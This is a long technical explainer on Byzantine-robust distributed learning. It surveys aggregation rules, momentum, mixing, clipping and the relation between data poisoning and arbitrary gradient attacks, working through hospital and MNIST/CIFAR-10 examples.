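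β = √(1 − 24γL)

where γ is the learning rate and L limits how fast the gradient changes as the parameters move. With small steps, old gradients remain nearly correct. In longer runs, the proof uses a smaller γ and a β closer to 1, so the noise in honest messages can become as small as necessary. This removes the obstacle that makes Krum's 2017 theorem fail late in training.

### Centred clipping

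Karimireddy and colleagues also designed an aggregation rule that does not look for a middle value. Centred clipping starts from a reference point v, usually the server's output in the previous round. The server measures how far each contribution lies from v, shortens any difference longer than a limit τ, and moves v by the average of the results:

v(new) = v + (1/n) · Σ (mᵢ − v) · min(1, τ/‖mᵢ − v‖)

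In the five-number example, suppose v = 1 and τ = 0.5. The differences are 0, 0.2, 0.1, −0.2 and 9, and the rule shortens the last to 0.5. Their average is then 0.12, and adding it to v gives an output of 1.12, compared with the honest mean of 1.025. Replacing the 10 with a million would not change the output, because no participant can move it by more than τ/n. An unusual honest contribution still counts, though with reduced weight. One pass is usually enough and takes about as long as averaging.

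The original guarantee for centred clipping is weak. It covers at most about 10% Byzantine participants, and its error bound contains a factor of 4,000. Farhadkhani and colleagues object that it also requires the server to know the noise level to set τ. The choice of τ made little difference in Karimireddy's experiments, but Farhadkhani's results depended on β. With β = 0.99, centred clipping withstood the small-shift attack but did badly when attackers trained on false labels. With β = 0.9, it could do well.

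A closely related rule, the multidimensional Huber estimator, has a much better guarantee. *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* bounds its robustness coefficient by 2f/(n − 3f), which is 1 for 20 participants and f = 4, compared with 2.67 for the trimmed mean. The bound applies only when fewer than a third of the participants are Byzantine.

### How fast the error falls

With momentum and a suitable robust rule, Karimireddy and colleagues proved that the average squared gradient over T rounds is at most of order

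√( (σ²/T) · (1/n + f/n) )

ignoring constants and terms that shrink faster. The bound approaches zero as training continues, and quadrupling the number of rounds halves it. It assumes that honest participants draw samples from the same distribution.

The 1/n term shrinks as more participants join, which is the usual benefit of averaging, but the f/n term does not shrink if the share of Byzantine participants stays the same. With 1,000 participants, 100 of them Byzantine, the bracket is 0.101, compared with 0.001 if none were Byzantine. Reaching the same bound therefore takes roughly 100 times as many rounds, which removes much of the benefit of having many machines.

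Farhadkhani and colleagues showed that momentum does not need a special aggregation rule. Their theorem covers minimum-diameter averaging, the trimmed mean, the mean around the median, the geometric median, the coordinate-wise median and a variant of Krum, for any f < n/2. It makes only the usual assumptions for training with noisy gradients, which are that the noise averages to zero with limited variance and that the gradient changes smoothly. When very few participants are Byzantine, the bounds for the first three rules, which average many contributions, improve as n grows, while the bounds for the other three, which find a central point, get worse. These are upper bounds, so they don't prove that extra participants would harm training.

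The experiments consisted of 7,560 training runs with several attacks and values of the momentum coefficient β. With five Byzantine participants out of 15 on MNIST or 25 on CIFAR-10, robust rules with β = 0.99 consistently came close to the accuracy of training without attackers. The same rules without momentum could fail badly, especially against small shifts. Momentum alone was not enough either, since on CIFAR-10 a rule that lacked the required robustness property did equally badly with and without it.

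### Expelling suspects

The server can also keep the history itself and use it to remove participants. *Byzantine Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Alistarh, Allen-Zhu and Li, 2018) introduced such a method for convex losses, where every flat point is a global minimum. The server keeps a running average of each participant's gradients. After k rounds, the noise in an honest participant's average shrinks by a factor of about √k, so the honest averages lie close together. The server permanently removes anyone whose average is too far from the others.

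An attacker might pass this test with errors that cancel over time but do harm when they occur. A second test therefore tracks the average inner product between each participant's gradients and the model's displacement from its starting point. Attackers who pass both tests can do only negligible damage.

To bring the loss within ε of its minimum, the method needs a number of rounds of order

(1/ε²) · (1/n + (f/n)²)

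apart from logarithmic factors and a term of order 1/ε. Alistarh and colleagues proved that no method can improve on this main term. If 10% of participants are Byzantine, (f/n)² is 0.01, whereas the corresponding term in the momentum bound is 0.1. Adding participants therefore keeps speeding up training until there are about 100 of them, rather than about ten.

The two bounds measure different things, however, and the better one needs a stronger assumption. Alistarh and his co-authors assume that the noise never exceeds a fixed limit, which rules out even a normal distribution. The momentum bound requires only finite variance, so it still holds if an honest participant occasionally sends an extreme gradient.

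*Byzantine-Resilient Non-Convex Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2020), by Allen-Zhu, Alistarh and co-authors, extends expulsion to losses with many valleys. Its method, SafeguardSGD, generally beat earlier defences when training an image classifier on CIFAR-10. Training on honest gradients alone gave 91.7% accuracy, while the best earlier defences reached 60% to 70% when attackers reversed their gradients or sent old ones. SafeguardSGD is also proven to reach a local minimum, whereas the momentum proofs guarantee only a nearly flat point, which may be a saddle, where the loss still falls in some directions.

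Karimireddy and colleagues consider permanent removal a high-risk decision. SafeguardSGD can clear its list of suspects periodically, but then the result depends on how often it does. The hospital with unusual patients is especially vulnerable to removal, because its gradients differ from the others in the same way every round, as a persistent attacker's would.

### What momentum cannot remove

In 2026, Ruan and colleagues separated the error due to noise from the error due to differing data. In the simplest case, where G² limits how far apart honest gradients can be, the average squared gradient after T rounds is at most of order

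- (Δ₀ + σ²)/√T + κσ² + κG² without momentum
- (Δ₀ + (1 + κ)σ²)/√T + κG² with momentum

where Δ₀ is the excess loss at the start. Momentum removes the permanent noise term κσ². It does not make the temporary terms shrink faster than 1/√T, and it leaves κG² unchanged because averaging a participant's gradients over time cannot make its data more like everyone else's.

Ruan and his co-authors proved matching lower bounds by constructing an aggregation rule that makes the largest error κ permits and always pushes the model towards a distorted objective. No analysis based only on κ can improve the guarantee by more than a constant factor, though a particular rule such as the trimmed mean may do better in practice. The noise floor can also be much higher than the 2021 theorem suggested. For 20 participants and f = 4, f/n is 0.2, while Krum's κ is at least 1.29.

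Their MNIST experiments with 17 honest participants separated the effect of small batches from the effect of differing data. When participants had similar data but used one image per round, robust rules did much worse than averaging, but adding momentum made them do about as well. When participants had very different data and used 64 images per round, momentum made almost no difference, and the gap between robust rules and averaging remained. With four Byzantine participants, one image per round and very different data, momentum helped against all three attacks tested but never closed the gap.

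### Faster training

If participants compute exact gradients, there is no sampling noise and the server doesn't need a history. *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* treats the output of a robust rule as the true gradient plus a bounded error. In the simplest case, the squared error is at most κG², whatever the attackers do. Many existing results on optimisation with inexact gradients therefore apply directly.

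One benefit is acceleration. For a loss with greatest curvature L and least curvature μ, ordinary gradient descent needs a number of rounds proportional to L/μ, while accelerated methods need a number proportional to √(L/μ), or about a tenth as many if L/μ is 100. However, accelerated methods tolerate fewer attackers. In the worst case, the tolerated share falls from order μ/L to order (μ/L)^1.5, or from about 1% to 0.1% in this example, ignoring constants.

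The paper's experiments used 40 honest participants and one Byzantine participant, with moderately different data. Ordinary gradient descent took 339 rounds to reach its final error, and the accelerated method reached the same error in 171. A third method took only ten, but its server does extra calculations with a substitute loss, which comes from the server's own small dataset or from a trusted participant. Relying on either one partly gives up the aim of trusting no single source. The theory covers only strongly convex losses and does not include momentum computed by participants.

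In federated learning, a server often contacts only some participants in each round, and by chance most of those it contacts may be Byzantine. *Theoretical Foundations of Communication-Efficient, Robust, and Practical Distributed and Federated Optimization* (Malinovskii, 2026) proves that training can remain robust despite such rounds if the method limits the length of gradient differences.

Sending full vectors may also take too much bandwidth. In *Accelerating Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning with Compressed Communication* (Li, Liu and Yi, 2026), each participant averages its gradients, then averages the results. It compares this second average with the server's copy and sends only the largest entries of the difference (the top 10% in the main experiments). The server updates its copies and applies a robust rule to them.

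Double momentum has about half the variance of single momentum when each new gradient has a small weight η. Halving η in single momentum would reduce the variance nearly as much. The more distinctive benefit of double momentum is that it shrinks one error term that compression makes worse. That term is proportional to η⁴, compared with η² in the method's predecessor.

Double momentum needs on the order of 1/ε⁴ rounds to reduce the gradient's length to ε, which is equivalent to the 1/√T rate above. A second version needs only on the order of 1/ε³. Its participants evaluate each new sample at both the current and the previous parameters, which corrects for outdated gradients but doubles the number of gradient calculations. In a test with eight Byzantine participants out of 20, both versions outperformed earlier compressed methods under four attacks. Neither can reduce the squared gradient below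 a level of order κG², however long training continues.

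## What happens when honest participants differ?

The error that remains after using momentum comes from differences in participants' data. No training method can completely remove it, because a careful attacker can send exactly the same messages as an honest participant with unusual data.

Suppose 20 hospitals train a model with a single parameter θ, the number of days that patients need to recover from an operation. Each hospital's loss is ½(θ − x)², where x is the average among its own patients, so its gradient is θ − x. Sixteen hospitals send gradients that match an average of 10 days, and the other four send gradients that match 18 days. The server assumes that up to four participants are Byzantine. Two of the possible explanations are:

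- The four hospitals reporting 18 days are attackers with invented records. The honest average is 10 days.
- Those four are honest and treat mostly elderly patients, while four of the other 16 are attackers posing as ordinary hospitals. The honest average is (12 × 10 + 4 × 18)/16 = 12 days.

In both cases the server receives the same 20 gradients in every round. Records of past behaviour can expose attackers who imitate sampling noise, but they don't help here because every participant behaves consistently throughout. Any estimate the server chooses is at least one day away from 10 or from 12.

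### A floor that training cannot lower

The size of this error depends on G², the limit on honest gradients' average squared distance from the honest average. In the second explanation, 12 honest hospitals are 2 days from the honest average and 4 are 6 days from it, so G² must be at least (12 × 4 + 4 × 36)/16 = 12. In the first, the honest hospitals agree exactly, so their average squared distance is 0, which is also within a limit of 12.

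In *Fixing by Mixing*, Allouah and colleagues used two indistinguishable cases of this kind to prove a lower bound. They adapted the argument from Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*. If a method guarantees a squared honest gradient of at most ε for all smooth losses within the limit G², then

ε ≥ ¼ · f/(n − 2f) · G² ≥ ¼ · (f/n) · G²

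For the hospitals, the middle expression is ¼ × 4/12 × 12 = 1, the square of the one-day error. The number of rounds does not appear in the bound, so longer training cannot lower it.

### What robust gradient descent achieves

*Fixing by Mixing* also gives a guarantee of the same order. Suppose participants compute exact gradients, the aggregation rule has robustness coefficient κ, and the server takes T steps with learning rate 1/L, where L limits how fast the gradient changes. The returned model θ̂ then satisfies

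‖∇L_H(θ̂)‖² ≤ 4κG² + 4L · (L_H(θ₀) − L*)/T

Here θ₀ is the starting model and L* is the lowest possible honest loss. The left side measures how far the honest participants' gradients are from cancelling out. The term 4κG² is the aggregation rule's weakness multiplied by the honest participants' disagreement, and it stays the same however long training lasts. The last term is the gap between the starting model's honest loss and L*, multiplied by the limit on curvature and divided by the number of rounds, so doubling the rounds halves it.

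The argument behind the theorem follows the loss from round to round. The rule's squared error in one round is at most κG², so each step lowers the honest loss by at least

(‖∇L_H(θ)‖² − κG²)/(2L)

The loss cannot fall by more than the initial gap, so the gradient norm cannot stay far above √κ · G for many rounds. Summing over all T rounds bounds the average squared gradient norm by κG² + 2L(L_H(θ₀) − L*)/T. The published theorem has larger constants because the server must return the model from a single round. The server does not have access to the honest gradient, so it picks the round where the aggregated gradient has the smallest norm.

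The guarantee matches the floor, up to a constant factor, when κ is of order f/n. For the hospitals, a rule with the smallest possible κ, ⅓, could leave an average squared gradient of 4, compared with the floor of 1. The trimmed mean leaves exactly 4, because it discards all four 18s and four of the 10s and returns 10 days, two days from the honest average in the second explanation.

Krum and the two medians fall short of this standard because their κ is at least ⅓ no matter how small the share of attackers is, as Allouah and colleagues proved.

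### Copying an honest participant

Karimireddy and colleagues showed that these rules can perform badly in practice. In one MNIST experiment, all 20 participants were honest, but each digit was rarer than the one before, and different participants held different digits. In another, the digits were equally common, and five of the 25 participants were attackers who all copied the same honest participant. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

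| Rule | No attackers, similar data | No attackers, different data | Copying, similar data | Copying, different data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 98.8 | 98.8 | 93.2 | 92.7 |
| Krum | 98.0 | 89.9 | 90.4 | 37.3 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 97.7 | 80.4 | 90.8 | 64.3 |
| Geometric median | 98.6 | 82.6 | 92.9 | 78.9 |
| Centred clipping | 98.8 | 98.8 | 93.2 | 91.5 |

Even without attackers, models trained with Krum or the medians learned mainly the two or three most common digits. Using more images per round could have fixed a similar failure caused by sampling noise, but it does not make a participant with only sevens resemble one with only twos.

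No filter can detect the copying attack, because every vector the server receives is a gradient computed by an honest participant. The attack makes one participant's data determine six of the 25 vectors. This has little effect when participants have similar data.

### Averaging before aggregating

Both main repairs make the contributions more alike before the server applies a robust rule. Bucketing, which Karimireddy and his co-authors proposed, shuffles the contributions at random, divides them into groups of s, and passes only the group averages to the rule. Over all possible shuffles, the average of s honest contributions has about 1/s of the variance of the individual contributions.

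However, one attacker can control the average of its whole group. With 20 participants, four attackers and groups of two, about 69% of shuffles put the attackers in four different groups, so they control 40% of the averages instead of 20% of the contributions. The variance may also fail to shrink. If a shuffle pairs each elderly-care hospital with another one, the group averages are still 10 and 18. *Fixing by Mixing* points out that such unlucky rounds give attackers their best chance to do damage, and over thousands of rounds some will occur. Bucketing's guarantee therefore holds on average but not in every round.

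Nearest-neighbour mixing, the method in *Fixing by Mixing*, involves no chance. The server replaces each contribution with the average of its n − f nearest contributions, including itself, and then applies a robust rule. In the five-number example with f = 1, each contribution becomes an average of four:

| Contribution | Its four nearest | After mixing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 | 1.025 |
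| 1.0 | 0.8, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 | 1.025 |
| 1.1 | 0.8, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 | 1.025 |
| 1.2 | 0.8, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 | 1.025 |
| 10 | 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 10 | 3.325 |

The median, the trimmed mean and Krum now all return 1.025, the honest mean, instead of 1.1.

Mixing helps most when honest participants form large groups that disagree. In the earlier example of ten honest −1s, ten honest 1s and one Byzantine 1, mixing turns every −1 into 0 and every 1 into 0.1. The median falls from 1 to 0.1, close to the honest mean of 0.

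Mixing works less well when the lone outlier is honest. If the 10 in the five-number example is instead an honest 1.9, mixing changes it to 1.3 and each of the other four numbers to 1.025. The median falls from 1.1 to 1.025, farther from the honest mean of 1.2.

Allouah and colleagues proved that mixing changes a rule's coefficient from κ to at most

8f/(n − f) · (κ + 1)

With ten attackers among 1,000 participants, mixing reduces Krum's bound from about 6.1 to 0.57. The formula improves on κ only when fewer than one in nine participants are Byzantine, so with four attackers among 20, the bound rises from 8 to 18. Mixing takes O(n²d) time, like Krum.

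### Bucketing and mixing under attack

Mixing did much better in experiments than this formula suggests. Allouah and his co-authors used momentum to train an MNIST classifier with 17 participants, four of them Byzantine, and repeated the training under five attacks. Smaller values of a parameter α made the mix of digits more uneven across participants. At α = 0.1, which they call extreme, training without attackers reached 98.0% accuracy. The table shows each method's lowest accuracy across the five attacks.

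| Rule | Alone | With bucketing | With mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10.2% | 36.1% | 70.1% |
| Geometric median | 57.9% | 39.8% | 75.3% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 19.5% | 42.8% | 75.2% |
| Trimmed mean | 27.5% | 42.8% | 79.0% |

With bucketing, the trimmed mean and the median give identical results because they become the same rule. Groups of two turn 17 contributions into nine, and trimming four from each end leaves only the middle one. Bucketing did not help against every attack. Against the small-shift attack from *A Little Is Enough*, the geometric median reached 92.0% without bucketing and 81.3% with it.

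On CIFAR-10, two attackers among 17 participants used the same small-shift attack. When the participants' data differed moderately (α = 1), bucketing with either median ended near 10% accuracy, no better than guessing. When the data differed only mildly (α = 10), bucketing stayed at 10% with the coordinate-wise median and barely reached 30% with the geometric median. Mixing was far more accurate in both settings. When the attackers instead trained on false labels, both repairs worked, though bucketing learned more slowly.

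### When a majority has no opinion

A fixed limit G² excludes even some very simple problems. In *Robust Distributed Learning*, Allouah and colleagues describe a least-squares problem with two honest participants, whose gradients are θ and 0. Their variance is θ²/4, which grows without limit as θ moves away from zero, so no value of G² is large enough. The paper therefore lets the differences grow with the honest gradient:

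(1/|H|) · Σ ‖∇Lᵢ(θ) − ∇L_H(θ)‖² ≤ G² + B² · ‖∇L_H(θ)‖², summing over the participants i in H

The least-squares problem satisfies this with G = 0 and B = 1, because the honest gradient is θ/2 and its square is also θ²/4.

This more realistic model lowers the number of attackers that any method can tolerate. The breakdown point is no longer one half but

f/n = 1/(2 + B²)

The hospital example shows why. Suppose only eight of the 20 hospitals treat a certain rare disease, and θ is now the recovery time from that disease. The other 12 are honest but have no relevant patients, so their gradients for θ are always zero. Of the eight, four honest hospitals report 10 days and four attackers report 1,000. Although 16 of the 20 participants are honest, the server receives four reports of each value and has no majority to follow. The attackers can make the error as large as they like by reporting a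 larger number.

In this example, the honest average gradient is a quarter of θ − 10, and the variance is always three times the square of that average. This gives B² = 3 and a breakdown point of one fifth, or four attackers among 20 participants. If B² were 8, the breakdown point would be one tenth.

When f/n is below the breakdown point, the floor becomes ¼ · f/(n − (2 + B²)f) · G², which rises steeply as f/n approaches that point. The lasting error of robust gradient descent becomes κG²/(1 − κB²), provided κB² is below 1. The factor 1 − κB² also slows the guaranteed progress of training. Ruan and colleagues proved matching bounds of this form for training with momentum.

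In an MNIST experiment in *Robust Distributed Learning*, ten honest participants each held images of a single digit and trained a linear classifier, while between one and nine attackers reversed their gradients. Even with mixing, Krum, the trimmed mean and both medians consistently failed once more than a quarter of the participants were Byzantine. This is consistent with the theory, in which a breakdown point of one quarter corresponds to B² = 2, although a particular rule may fail before the theoretical limit.

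For convex losses, the paper shows that B² = 2L/μ − 1 is always large enough, where L is the greatest curvature of any honest loss and μ is the constant in the Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality. If L/μ is 100, the guarantee with this value requires that fewer than one in 201 participants be attackers. The true B² may be much smaller, but an operator would struggle to measure it without knowing who is honest.

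### Limiting the length of gradients

Several experiments with robust rules, including those in *Fixing by Mixing*, also clipped gradients, shortening any that exceeded a fixed limit. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024) showed in *The Vital Role of Gradient Clipping in Byzantine-Resilient Distributed Learning* that this step matters more than previously recognised. However, a fixed limit has no worst-case guarantee. If the limit is 2 and every honest participant sends 100, the rule receives 2 from each of them, even though they all agree on 100.

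Their alternative, adaptive robust clipping, sets the limit from the gradients themselves. The server sorts them by length and shortens the k longest to the length of the next one, where

k = 2(f/n)(n − f), rounded down

With 20 participants and f = 4, the server shortens six gradients. In the five-number example, it shortens one, reducing the 10 to 1.2. Because k is at least f, the limit never exceeds the length of the longest honest gradient. Clipping raises a rule's coefficient from κ to at most 3κ, so the worst-case guarantee remains of the same order.

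Allouah and colleagues also proved that clipping can let training tolerate more attackers than the lowered breakdown point allows, if the honest gradients are small at the start. The impossibility proof relies on cases where attackers' gradients can be arbitrarily large. In the rare-disease example, if training starts at θ = 0, clipping shortens the attackers' gradients from 1,000 to 10, the length of the honest ones. For a well-chosen starting model, the tolerated share of attackers effectively rises from 1/(2 + B²) to one half.

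The theorem has little bearing on typical systems because its stated improvement over the old floor requires f/n to be within about 0.16% of the breakdown point, where that floor is already enormous. The experiments are more persuasive. On CIFAR-10, with one attacker among 17 participants, clipping improved every rule even though all already used mixing. The figures are again the lowest accuracy across five attacks.

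| Rule, with mixing | α = 0.2 | α = 0.2, clipped | α = 0.075 | α = 0.075, clipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean | 51.6% | 67.8% | 40.7% | 60.5% |
| Geometric median | 41.2% | 67.0% | 16.0% | 60.0% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 43.4% | 69.4% | 13.7% | 62.7% |
| Multi-Krum | 50.9% | 68.7% | 40.5% | 59.9% |
| Averaging, no attackers | 76.5% | – | 70.0% | – |

A single attacker could therefore almost ruin a model that mixing was supposed to protect. Accuracy also depends on the starting model. On MNIST, multiplying good starting parameters by five reduced accuracy to about 10% with or without clipping, but training from the same scaled parameters without attackers did equally badly.

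### Ignoring distant contributions

Clipped attackers can still pull the result, and if they all pull the same way, the bias accumulates. Wang, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data*, proved that for centred clipping and the closely related Huber estimator, the bias grows with both the share of attackers and the differences between honest participants. Their rule gives distant contributions no influence at all:

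v(new) = v + (1/n) · Σ (xᵢ − v), summing only over the contributions xᵢ within a distance τ of v

The server repeats this step, starting each time from the latest v. For the five numbers, starting from v = 1 with τ = 0.5, the estimate moves to 1.02 and then towards 1.025, the honest mean. The ideal τ depends on the variance of honest gradients, so the server estimates it from medians.

In an MNIST test, six of 20 participants were Byzantine, and the experimenters sorted 70% of the data by digit before distributing it. The new rule's lowest accuracy across six attacks was 92.1%, while six older rules, including Krum and the trimmed mean, each fell to about 10% under at least one attack. Mixing helped older rules in a separate test with less varied data, but those rules failed when more than 80% of the data was sorted.

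The choice of attacks partly explains this large lead. Wang and colleagues enlarged one attack's vectors to make them outliers, which their rule ignores. Against attackers who copied an honest participant, their rule reached 92.6%, compared with 95.7% for the Huber estimator, and it was also slightly behind against small shifts. The comparison leaves out adaptive clipping, so it does not show which method is best. The proven bounds do not show this either. With 20% attackers, the new rule's proven κ is 4, while *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* gives a bound of 1 for the Huber estimator.

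### The cost to honest minorities

Robust rules can ignore honest participants with unusual data, and the guarantee partly requires this. When 16 hospitals report exactly 10 days and four report 18, any rule with a finite κ must return 10, as in the earlier case of 16 zeros and four ones. If all 20 are honest, the correct average is 11.6, and the four elderly-care hospitals have no influence on the model. Mixing turns their 18s into 12s, but the rule still returns 10.

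The operator's choice of f determines how large a minority can lose its influence. The trimmed mean is 11.3 days with f = 1, 10.6 with f = 3 and 10 with f = 4. Setting f high as a precaution therefore mainly harms participants with unusual data, and average accuracy may not show this. A classifier can fail on the rarest digits and still score 80%, as the coordinate-wise median did in Karimireddy's test without attackers.

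One response is to reduce the influence of outliers without eliminating it. Centred clipping lost no accuracy in that test, and the copying attack lowered its accuracy by only about one percentage point when participants' data differed. But the accuracy of the Huber estimator, which Wang and colleagues show to be equivalent, fell to 9.8% when attackers sent large reversed gradients. So the rules that treat unusual honest participants best may be more vulnerable to crude attacks.

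A more flexible model might also help. Karimireddy and colleagues note that the floor disappears if one model can fit every honest participant's data, since all honest gradients are then zero at the solution. The hospitals could remove the disagreement that G² measures by adding a separate parameter for elderly patients, so that the model predicts 10 days for one group and 18 for the other. However, if only four hospitals have elderly patients, the other 16 send zeros for the new parameter. The median and the trimmed mean with f = 4 then return zero for it in every round, so the model never learns about elderly patients, which is the problem that B² describes.

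Another option is to group similar participants and train a separate model for each group. But attackers can take over a small group more easily. Four attackers posing as elderly-care hospitals would make up half of that group. Wang and colleagues note that one such clustering method was proposed without an analysis of its breakdown point.

With personalised models, each participant adjusts the shared model using its own data, which it has more reason to trust than anyone else's. If recovery times among elderly patients have a standard deviation of 8 days, an average over 16 patients is typically off by 2 days, while the robust shared estimate is off by 8 days. A neural network has many more parameters to adjust, so it needs more local data. Small hospitals with unusual patients would therefore benefit least from personalisation, although they have the most to gain from sharing data.

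## Is a bad data source as dangerous as a bad machine?

A hospital that invents patient records but otherwise follows the training procedure is poisoning data, while one that sends the server arbitrary numbers is a Byzantine participant. Guarantees against Byzantine participants also cover data poisoning, because a Byzantine participant can always send the gradients that false records would produce. But falsifying records is much easier than rewriting training software, and critics consider arbitrary gradients unrealistic when trusted organisations own the machines. If poisoned data were also much less harmful than arbitrary gradients, defending against Byzantine participants could be more than is needed.

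Data poisoning restricts an attacker in two ways. The attacker must choose the data before training starts, whereas a Byzantine participant can watch the other messages and change its own in every round. The loss function also limits which gradients any data can produce. If a thermometer's loss is |θ − x|, where x is its reading, its gradient is always −1 or 1 (unless θ = x). A false reading of a million then has the same effect as one just above θ, while a Byzantine thermometer could send a gradient of a million. With the squared loss ½(θ − x)², a false reading can produce any gradient the attacker wants in one round, but that reading also determines the gradient the thermometer sends at every other value of θ.

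### The same floor for both threats

The attackers in the example of 20 hospitals didn't need Byzantine machines. Correctly working machines would have sent the server the same messages if they had been given invented records of 18-day recoveries, or ordinary-looking records of 10-day ones. The lower bound of one day on the error therefore applies to data poisoning too.

Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning*, proved a general version for losses that satisfy the Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality with constant μ. With f poisoned participants, no method of the usual gradient-based kind can guarantee an excess loss below the order of

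(f/n) · G²/μ

Farhadkhani and colleagues also proved that momentum with the trimmed mean reaches an error of this order when the f participants are Byzantine. The freedom to send arbitrary gradients therefore increases the final training error by at most a constant factor. The bounds on the number of rounds also match, except that the Byzantine guarantee's term for sampling noise is L/μ times larger, where L limits how fast the gradients change. They suspect that this factor is unavoidable for the losses they consider.

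Their analysis also compares false data concentrated in a few participants with false data spread across all of them. If f participants hold entirely false data, and b of the m records of every other participant may be false too, the best achievable error is of order

(f/n) · G²/μ + (b/m) · σ²/μ

where σ² is the variance of gradients within one participant's data. For the hospitals, μ = 1 and G² = 12. If one hospital in 20 invents all its records, the first term is 0.6. If instead 5% of the records in every hospital are false, the second term is 0.2 when recovery times within a hospital have a standard deviation of 2 days, but 3.2 when it is 8 days. Concentrated poison does more harm only if the hospitals differ from one another more than the patients within each hospital do.

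### Turning a gradient attack into data

An earlier result converts one kind of attack directly into the other. Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks*, studied personalised learning, in which each user i has a local model θᵢ and everyone shares a global model ρ. Training minimises

Σ Lᵢ(θᵢ) + λ · Σ ‖ρ − θᵢ‖², summing over all users i

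The first sum fits each local model to its user's data, and the second keeps the local models close to the global one. In each round, user i sends 2λ(ρ − θᵢ), the gradient of its own penalty, and the server adds up these gradients to update ρ.

Suppose ten users have one-parameter models, and nine of them are honest and have so much data that their local models stay at 0. The tenth user wants the global model ρ to settle at 5. A Byzantine user can do this by sending −90λ in every round, because at ρ = 5 each honest user sends 10λ and the ten gradients cancel. A user whose local model is 50 also sends 2λ(5 − 50) = −90λ at that point, so the attacker can reach the same target by supplying a large dataset whose answers all come from a model with θ = 50.

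The theorem covers convex losses and a constant learning rate. It also requires that users who supply enough consistent data always end up with a local model close to the one that generated the data, as happens in linear and logistic regression. Under these conditions, a Byzantine user whose gradients converge can steer the global model to a given target if and only if the user could bring it as close to that target as they like by supplying a dataset instead.

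This equivalence concerns only where training ends, so it leaves out attackers who keep changing their gradients. *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* adds that the analysis does not apply to training with a robust aggregation rule, because the server in it sums the gradients. Farhadkhani and colleagues found a defence within their framework. If the penalty uses the distance ‖ρ − θᵢ‖ instead of its square, no user can send a gradient longer than λ without being caught, and the global model behaves much like a geometric median. In the example, the model would stay at 0 whether the tenth user attacks with gradients or with data.

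### Poisoned images for a neural network

Neural networks do not have convex losses, and their inputs give an attacker less control over the gradient. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, far fewer than a typical model has parameters, so images can produce only a small part of all possible gradients. Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier (2024), in *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning*, tested how much damage is still possible. In each round, they took the malicious gradient from a known attack and searched for images whose gradients came as close to it as possible.

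With plain gradient descent and averaging, poisoned images making up 1% of each batch were enough to ruin a model. Images that imitated the small-shift attack from *A Little Is Enough* made training diverge in three of four runs. Images that imitated a reversed gradient slowed training only slightly, whereas sending the reversed gradient itself reduced accuracy to about 10%, no better than guessing.

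Multi-Krum reduced the damage but did not reliably prevent it. With 5% of each batch poisoned and Multi-Krum set to tolerate 10% bad contributions, it accepted 91% of the poisoned images that imitated the small-shift attack, and accuracy fell sharply. Adam, a widely used training method that rescales each update, gave better protection. With 20% of each batch poisoned, the best accuracy fell only from about 67% to 62%, though the model needed 22 passes through the data to reach it instead of four. By contrast, even at 1%, malicious gradients reduced accuracy under Adam to about 10%.

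These attackers knew the model's current parameters and made new images for every round. The shape of the loss still limited them, but they did not have to commit to their data in advance, so they were closer to Byzantine participants than ordinary poisoners are. The experiments show that the limit from the loss does not protect a neural network by itself, but not how much it would help to also make attackers commit to their data in advance.

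### Where a bad machine does more harm

The results so far concern the loss on training data. *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* examines errors on new data and finds a gap between the two threats. It measures stability, where a training method is ε-stable if changing one honest training example changes the expected loss on any input by at most ε. The average difference between the errors on training data and new data is then also at most ε.

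The analysis uses SMEA, the rule that averages the tightest group of n − f contributions. For convex losses, and apart from a common factor that grows with the number of rounds, misbehaving participants worsen stability by an amount of order

- f/(n − f) under data poisoning
- at least √(f/(n − 2f)) under Byzantine failures, if f ≥ n/3

Ignoring constants, these are 0.5 and 1 with 30 participants and f = 10, and about 0.9 and 2.6 with f = 14.

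The proof for Byzantine failures uses the loss zθ, where z is a data value between −1 and 1. A participant's gradient is then the average of its data, whatever θ is. Suppose f = 10 of n = 30 participants are Byzantine. Ten honest participants hold only 1s and ten hold only −1s, so the honest average is 0 and the variance is 1. The Byzantine participants all send 2. SMEA averages the tightest group of 20, which is now the ten 2s and the ten 1s, with a variance of 0.25, so it returns 1.5 in every round.

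If a single honest example changes from 1 to 0, the Byzantine participants notice that one gradient is slightly smaller and switch to sending an enormous number. SMEA discards their values and averages the 20 honest gradients, which gives almost 0. The changed example therefore moves the output by about 1.5 in every round, and after T rounds with learning rate γ, the models trained with and without the change are about 1.5γT apart.

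Poisoned participants cannot copy this attack. They cannot send 2, because no data value exceeds 1, and they cannot react to the change, because they chose their data beforehand. The changed example may alter which participants SMEA selects, but any two groups of 20 out of 30 share at least ten members, so at most ten change. Each replacement moves the average by at most 2/20, so the output moves by at most 1, plus a tiny amount for the changed example itself. For convex losses, the part of the update that both runs share does not push the models farther apart, so these differences simply add up over the rounds.

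With 30 participants and f = 10, the gap is therefore modest, 1.5 against at most 1. It widens to a factor of order √n when almost half the participants misbehave. The effect on new data is also smaller than the instability. In the example the paper uses to prove that there is a gap in the error on new data too, that error is the instability divided by 4(n − f), which is 80 here.

This gap is consistent with the matching floors for training error. An attacker who pushes the model in the same direction every round causes a lasting increase in training loss, but the push stays the same when one example changes, so it creates no instability. Byzantine participants gain their advantage by switching between two behaviours. The 2024 floor also assumes that honest participants draw fresh data every round, so there is no fixed training set to overfit.

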